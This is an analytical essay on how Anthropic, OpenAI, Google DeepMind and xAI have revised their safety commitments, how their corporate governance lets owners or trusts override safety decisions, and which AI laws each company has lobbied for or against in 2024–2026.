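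The new conditions leave out the most likely case. The top developers are so close together that Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up, and it will seldom have strong evidence that every close competitor is careful. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul, where its commitment not to develop or deploy a model did not depend on what rivals did. Still, Anthropic delayed pretraining for its next model by six weeks in November 2026, even though neither condition clearly held and it had dropped its promise to pause.

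### Crossing a threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if it sees or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In July it clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible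 that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that they had not.

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found this in an amended share filing, which also dropped a sentence saying that none of Anthropic's current models exceeded the threshold. He found no separate announcement. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so readers cannot check the forecast.

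The declaration supports one of Anthropic's arguments for changing the policy. Williams and Freund say that under the old rules a company had a reason to deny crossing a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a ruinously expensive pause. Under the new rules Anthropic admitted it early, but the admission obliges the company to do less than it would have under the old ones. Anthropic now plans to log its critical development work and have AI check the logs for problems, run ambitious security projects, and publish its findings for outside review. It now only recommends, for the whole industry, that developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause a catastrophe.

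### The second framework

Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic (2026) calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so a regulator enforcing SB 53 could probably do little if the company broke a rule that appears only in that policy. The compliance framework is the weaker framework on Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to create one.

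The lack of binding rules on internal use matters because an AI system can do harm before anyone sells it. Anthropic covers some internal models in its risk reports, but it does so under the voluntary policy. There is a reasonable case for the flexibility Amodei defended, since a company fined for every missed goal would set easier goals. Outsiders should still give more weight to the commitments in Anthropic's legal document, because the company cannot freely ignore them.

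### OpenAI's and Google's frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework, adding that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

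These conditions are better than nothing, and the public announcement is the most useful, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. But one careless company is enough to trigger the clause, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of the conditions.

In the same version, OpenAI said it would stop developing a model that reached the critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. It at least partly kept this promise when it paused some of its training over Astra in August 2026.

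Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 was weaker from the start. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, Google would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In February 2025 Google recast the safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Later versions cover more dangers, including manipulation and misaligned models. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether anybody at Google could halt a release without top executives' approval.

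Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies gave themselves more room to do less on safety if a rival did less. Anthropic's competitors copied the idea of a framework, as it had hoped, but they also arrived at much the same exception. Because these changes came so close together, competitive pressure explains them better than a flaw in any one company's character.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, but the companies' own documents support the reviewers' finding.

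### Military work

Several companies have reversed their bans on military use. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when it deleted the phrase without announcing the change. After journalists noticed, OpenAI said that it wanted clearer rules, that some national security work was beneficial and that it still forbade using its tools to develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with the defense company Anduril on systems to counter drones.

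In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. In a public explanation that Hassabis co-wrote, Google cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Meta had barred military use of its Llama models but opened them to US defense agencies in November 2024. Anthropic made exceptions to its usage rules for selected government agencies the same year.

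Google withdrew its promise on military AI openly, while OpenAI did so quietly. Someone can sincerely conclude that democracies need good military AI, so neither change shows that the company stopped caring about catastrophic risk. But Google's promise had helped to calm a staff revolt, and employees who stayed because of it had no say when Google dropped it seven years later. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its two remaining limits in the dispute with the Pentagon.

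### Promises kept

Anthropic has kept some of its safety promises, though the companies' record also includes many failures. Its first policy required stronger biological safeguards once its models became capable enough, and it put them in place in May 2025. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 the following February. Version 3.0 of its policy required a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 report is evidence that it is still meeting this requirement.

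Anthropic has also met some of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. By April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security projects, which is not much of an achievement in itself, and finished an internal report on data retention. A harder goal was to develop an internal method for getting around its biological safeguards that would find at least as much as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic was only moderately confident it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic made that assessment itself and can change the goals whenever it likes.

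The other companies have kept promises too. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models, and Wang and colleagues credited only these two companies with sharing non-public information with the government. The Future of Life Institute also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Google has kept updating its framework since Seoul.

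Most of the promises that the companies kept involve testing, writing or building something, which a rich company can do while it continues to train and sell models. The promises they weakened were mostly about stopping the training or sale of models.

### Is it fair to hold them to the old wording?

The companies defend themselves partly by saying that they made their early promises in ignorance. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chatbots, and telling when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold proved much harder than it had hoped. Its models soon passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were available before the trials finished. A company acting alone may also be unable to build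 some of the safeguards that the highest safety levels might have required. This is a good defense of many of the technical changes, because nobody benefits when a company follows a bad test just because it promised to in 2023.

Anthropic's defense of dropping the pause is weaker. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but Anthropic had considered the risk before 2026. Amodei was worried about an arms race in 2017, and the first version of the policy already had an exception for a reckless competitor.

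A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, because a company needs no promise to do what is easy. A promise that lapses as soon as competitors get close gives the public no assurance in the situation it was meant for. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless.

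It is too strong to say Anthropic broke its pledge, because it announced the change and said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But people who had relied on the pledge lost the same protection as if Anthropic had broken it. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic than most critics and came to see the new policy fairly positively. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and would rather it admitted its limits than left in place a promise it would not follow. Even so, they say Anthropic had let people think the pledge was binding and failed to correct them.

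The old policy led Anthropic to build better biological safeguards, so calling its promises "worthless" is also too strong. The promises had value as long as the burden of keeping them was manageable, but a pause would have been too great a burden. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could keep even if its competitors made none, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Outsiders could check these more easily than a promise to "strongly consider" a pause.

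## Can owners and investors override the stated mission?

Requiring board approval for dangerous releases protects the public only if the board is able and willing to refuse. That depends on who picks the directors, what their legal duties are, and how badly the company needs the money.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to show the difference this makes. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but he offered so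 much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

The law allows directors to put the public first but almost never forces them to. It sets no weights for the three interests. Directors meet the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Releasing a risky model to keep up with competitors would nearly always pass that test, and so would withholding it.

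Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), so about 18,000 shares, roughly a millionth of the company, would have been enough. But people who own that much stock usually sue about money, and people harmed by a model cannot sue under this law unless they own shares.

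A public benefit corporation must also report to its stockholders on its purpose at least every two years. Anthropic has promised to do so publicly every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals that Anthropic chose, including that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved".

### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. It capped what investors could earn, and the nonprofit would keep anything above the cap. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission.

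In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees and others objected, and the company dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. A recapitalization that October removed the profit caps and turned the commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the stock, and Microsoft held about 27 percent.

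The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
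- The committee's chair may not sit on the commercial board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

This is stricter for safety decisions than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors balance safety against profit. It also lets someone go to court on the public's behalf.

The weak point is that many foundation directors also sit on the commercial board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, said the settlement was better than earlier proposals, but that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who serves only on the foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings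 without a vote.

The foundation has a conflict of interest too. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, which would make a 26 percent stake worth about $220 billion. If halting a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $22 billion that it could have given away.

The corporate law scholar Jesse Fried doubts that the restructuring solves the underlying problem. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in which he and his co-authors warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", meaning that people appointed to guard a company's mission may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. The Ben & Jerry's case shows how an owner may be able to bypass guardians it can't outvote. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the company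 announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and on May 18 a nine-person jury unanimously rejected it after about two hours of deliberation. The jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue, because he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). They did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same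 day. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

So OpenAI won without any court deciding whether it had kept its promises as a charity. The evidence about the founders' motives is more useful than the verdict. In a 2017 diary, Brockman wondered what would get him to a billion dollars. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk, and worried that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and then converted it a few months later, it would turn out to have been a lie. Musk wanted a company too, as long as he controlled it. Sutskever and Brockman emailed him that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI, and that OpenAI existed partly to stop anyone from getting that. Musk left in 2018, after proposing that Tesla absorb OpenAI.

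The founders seem to have both wanted money and feared what one person might do with AGI. But within two years of starting a charity, they were willing to change its legal form if it made raising money harder.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has never been a charity. It published its structure on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The public benefit in its charter matches its advertised purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The November offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

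| Class of stock | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including three of the seven directors |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the other four directors |
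| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Amodei owned only about 2 percent of Anthropic before the offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without special shares, other investors could easily have outvoted him. The special shares prevent that, and Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If investors wanted to delete the public benefit purpose, the board would first have to propose the change, and the trust's four directors could refuse. Even if the board did propose it, the founders could vote it down.

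The founders' control has limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the seven can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Ordinary investors could then decide the outcome when the founders are divided, which may well be when a safety decision is hardest. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board at once.

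The trust outlasts the founders. It has five seats, and its trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Stokel-Walker quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and notes that the founders helped to pick the first trustees. The members in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that a fifth, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers, though Cuéllar may have been independent.

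The trust can also lose its majority by failing to fill a vacant seat. A director it had appointed resigned in May 2026, and it still had not replaced him in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. The trust had appointed three of the six directors, so Amodei, as chief executive, had the casting vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

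### Who can overrule the trust?

The cover of Anthropic's S-1 gives the trust the right to elect and remove directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) adds advance notice of certain important actions. A trustee who objects to a release would have to persuade the trust's directors to stop it, or replace them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, overstates the trust's power by describing a body that can block major decisions.

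The same 2023 article describes a safeguard for investors that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees. loops found no such power in the pre-offering charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic has since published both that agreement and the one among the founders as exhibits to the S-1.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the wording on the filing's cover if changing the trust is among the "limited matters" on which employees vote. The staff, not outside investors, would then decide between the founders and the trust. Many of them fear AI enough to take the trust's side. But they own stock, and most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits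 show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic's employees would also lose their Class E shares if they went to work for a rival.

Anthropic's harshest critics say that none of these safeguards makes the company trustworthy. They say Amodei gave early investors the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which by Anthropic's own description did. Some employees answer that Anthropic had held back in practice but never had a policy of doing so. The critics reply that a company raising money for dangerous technology should not leave investors with a false impression, even unintentionally.

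The critics also doubt that the board would stop Amodei. One of the trust's appointees, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, had no visible record of concern about catastrophic risk. Before the S-1, outsiders could not tell whether the trust's directors could fire the chief executive. In a 2025 memo about money from Gulf states, Amodei conceded that the hope of future investment gives investors some soft power. The critics conclude that unless the governance changes, staff should treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier developer that will race when it has to.

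Defenders of the trust say that a body is not powerless just because others can overrule it in extreme cases. Congress can override a president's veto, but presidents still have plenty of power. This is a good reply to the claim that the trust has no power, and publishing the agreements answers part of the complaint about secrecy. The argument is weaker against doubts that the trustees would act, because there is no public case of the trust stopping management from doing anything.

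### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in its S-1 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that the warning is brief and that the filing mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, as if Anthropic wanted to have a grand mission and still look like a normal company. An investor who read only the S-1 would be much less worried than someone who had read Hubinger's posts about AI killing all humans.

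Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would take the other pacing measures only if the whole industry did. A month later, the company delayed pretraining by six weeks without waiting for other companies. It did more than it had led investors to expect, which counts in its favor.

Amodei's public statements and Anthropic's S-1 differ most sharply on automated AI research. In September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down partly because AI is playing a growing role in building its own successors. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the S-1 is "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve the next generation, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei could consistently believe both that the loop is dangerous and that Anthropic can't survive without it. But investors can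 sue over a misleading prospectus, so the S-1 is probably the better guide to what the company will do if nobody makes it stop.

### Bills that come due anyway

Investors without votes can still have a lot of influence if the company needs their money. In October, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a November Fortune article, puts all its future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the $895 billion equals about 13 years of sales at that rate. The $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand, plus the proceeds of the share offering, would cover less than a quarter of the commitments.

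A company with large fixed spending commitments has to keep growing, and this can change its safety decisions. In an invented example, a company sells $60 billion of AI services a year and spends $50 billion on computing. Withholding a new model would cut its sales by a fifth, to $48 billion. If it pays only for the computing it uses, its computing bill also falls by a fifth, to $40 billion, and it still makes $8 billion. If it has promised to pay the full $50 billion, it loses $2 billion. The model's risks are the same in both cases, but the managers have a much stronger reason to decide that it is safe in the second.

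Some of Anthropic's financing adds to the pressure to earn revenue. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so it can make a missed target painful even though it holds no votes at Anthropic beyond any that the law requires. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the rent on chips at 9 percent interest. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so an unpaid balance doubles in just under eight years.

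Financial commitments on this scale make it harder for a company to slow down alone, because a rival's release could take its customers while it still has bills to pay. They can also give a careful company a reason to want a slowdown that binds everyone, which would make that loss less likely.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind doesn't have to raise money from outsiders, because its owner, Alphabet, can fund its research from advertising profits. That protects it from investors but not from Alphabet. DeepMind spent years asking for more legal independence, partly so that no single company would control very powerful AI, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis now answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

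Alphabet is an ordinary corporation with no public benefit in its charter. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News notes that the words were not legally binding. DeepMind's safety councils are part of the company whose products they review.

xAI has even less. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and had given up that status by May 2024, with no public announcement. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose shares give Musk "significant voting power", in the words of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Neither company has a counterpart to OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. Musk's own views on safety matter more at xAI than Amodei's or Altman's do at their companies, because there is so little else to rely on.

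### A profitable model that the safety team wants to withhold

Suppose that a company has finished a model that would earn billions, and its safety team wants to keep it off the market.

| Company | Who would decide | Who could reverse a decision to release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman or someone he designates, on the advice of an internal safety group | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or the foundation by replacing directors |
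| Anthropic | Probably Amodei, though the prospectus leaves this unclear | The board, on which the trust can appoint a majority |
| Google DeepMind | Senior executives at DeepMind and Google | Pichai, or Alphabet's board |
| xAI | Musk | SpaceX's board, in theory |

If the chief executive sided with the safety team, outside investors would struggle to force a release at any of the four companies. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they can't elect a majority of the board, and a lawsuit would probably fail because directors are allowed to put the public benefit ahead of profit. At the other two, the founders control the vote. Investors could still sell their shares or refuse to lend, which would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than Alphabet.

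If the chief executive wanted to release the model, OpenAI would have the clearest formal way to stop it, because its committee can halt a single release without firing anyone. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two trust-appointed directors, but Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board. Replacing directors, the trust's last resort, is a slow and drastic way to stop one release.

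The OpenAI committee's power has a practical weakness. Its members don't work at the company, so they would have to learn of the safety team's objection before the launch, and the safety team reports to managers who answer to Altman.

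## What laws do the companies support and oppose?

AI companies often say that competition keeps them from being more careful. A law could help by binding their competitors too. A company that means what it says should therefore accept binding rules on itself, and its lobbying is a fair test of whether it does.

Some of a company's endorsements reveal very little about its intentions. It can praise regulation in general while fighting every bill that would regulate it, or back a weak bill to head off a stronger one. Its positions are most informative when they concern a specific bill that would restrict it and that could still pass or fail.

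### Positions on the main bills

OpenAI's general statements have been a poor guide to its lobbying. In autumn 2022 the company urged European officials not to treat systems like GPT-3 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to internal documents later reported by Time magazine. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

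California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was the first big test of all four companies. Developers who spent over $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Google and Meta also wrote to oppose it. Meta mainly worried that nobody would release open-weight models if they could be held liable for what other people did with them.

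Anthropic asked for amendments that would drop a planned new regulator and limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of this, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. So Anthropic helped to weaken the bill before becoming the most favorable of the four. To his credit, Musk backed the bill outright even though it would have covered xAI, but Newsom vetoed it.

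| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Sought amendments, then cautiously favorable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed before passage | Sought an easier way to comply; welcomed the final law | No endorsement; its trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed; called the final law a positive step |
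| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Criticized an early version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | No endorsement; its trade groups opposed | An industry alliance it co-founded opposed |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Supported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Federal preemption of state laws | Opposed without strong federal rules | Favors | Favors | Favors |

Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with the federal government's AI testing center. OpenAI had already done both, so it would have qualified without doing anything more.

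In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This gives Anthropic too much credit for the RAISE Act, a New York law. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark had complained that the act was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, although the sponsors had written it to exempt such companies. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's SB 53 and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic and OpenAI praised the revised version.

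The companies have been most willing to accept laws that require what they already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus among state and international rules that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. The leading developers had these frameworks before any law required them.

Support for mandatory outside audits is a better test of a company's intentions, because audits give people outside the company a say. Anthropic supported SB 315, the first state law to require them. OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed another bill in the same state, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a similar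 division over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

### Preemption

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In 2025 the Senate considered a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, with no federal safety rules in return. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for preemption that March, and Google and Meta lobbied for the freeze. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the freeze in a newspaper article and proposed a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate rejected the freeze by 99 votes to 1, though Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that big tech companies would keep pushing for freedom from state rules.

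In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state regulation of AI model development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports objections from industry, labor and civil society groups. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good.

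Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. On June 10, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

A company can have good reasons to want one national rule, since complying with 50 different ones wastes effort that could go into safety. But if it mainly wanted uniformity, it could ask Congress to adopt the strictest state law for the whole country. It is hard to explain a company's support for overriding state laws with little or nothing to replace them as a wish for more safety.

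### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had campaigned for California's AI safety bill SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits that had criticized it.

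OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit at the time. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with him. OpenAI had some reason to ask, because Musk had given money years earlier to one of the seven, the Future of Life Institute. Encode said it had never received funding from Musk.

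Kwon's explanation justifies OpenAI's questions about Musk's money much better than its demand for documents about SB 53, a bill unrelated to the lawsuit. The Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group, said OpenAI had also asked about the group's contacts with journalists and congressional offices. Even if OpenAI's lawyers only meant to be thorough, a small nonprofit that faces legal bills for criticizing a company may criticize it less. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Calvin refused to hand over the messages, and he says OpenAI never replied to his objection.

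### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future, the larger group, wants light national rules instead of state ones. In February it planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its main funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave his own money, although *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs as "backed by OpenAI". His donations are therefore better evidence about him than about company policy, but they still matter because he helps run the company. Meta set up separate super PACs, which focused on state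 races.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safety rules. The sum is modest for Anthropic, but it went toward electing people who would regulate the company.

Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and lost a New York congressional primary in June. Other legislators can see from this that writing an AI safety law might hurt their chances of election, although Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

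Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, spending $7.4 million by October 26 while holding $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though candidates lose for many reasons.

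### Anthropic's leaked bill

Until October 2026, Anthropic's lobbying record looked clearly better than its rivals'. On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been quietly showing to congressional offices, and some of Anthropic's usual allies were furious.

The draft required outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. To block a model, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the model would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

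*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the company's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July after revising an earlier version. Both would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but leave child safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escapes from containment and automated AI research.

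His main objections concern enforcement. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the court had no instruction to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

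The draft was also weaker than the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) had published in June.

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should displace them only if federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Displaces the three main state laws |
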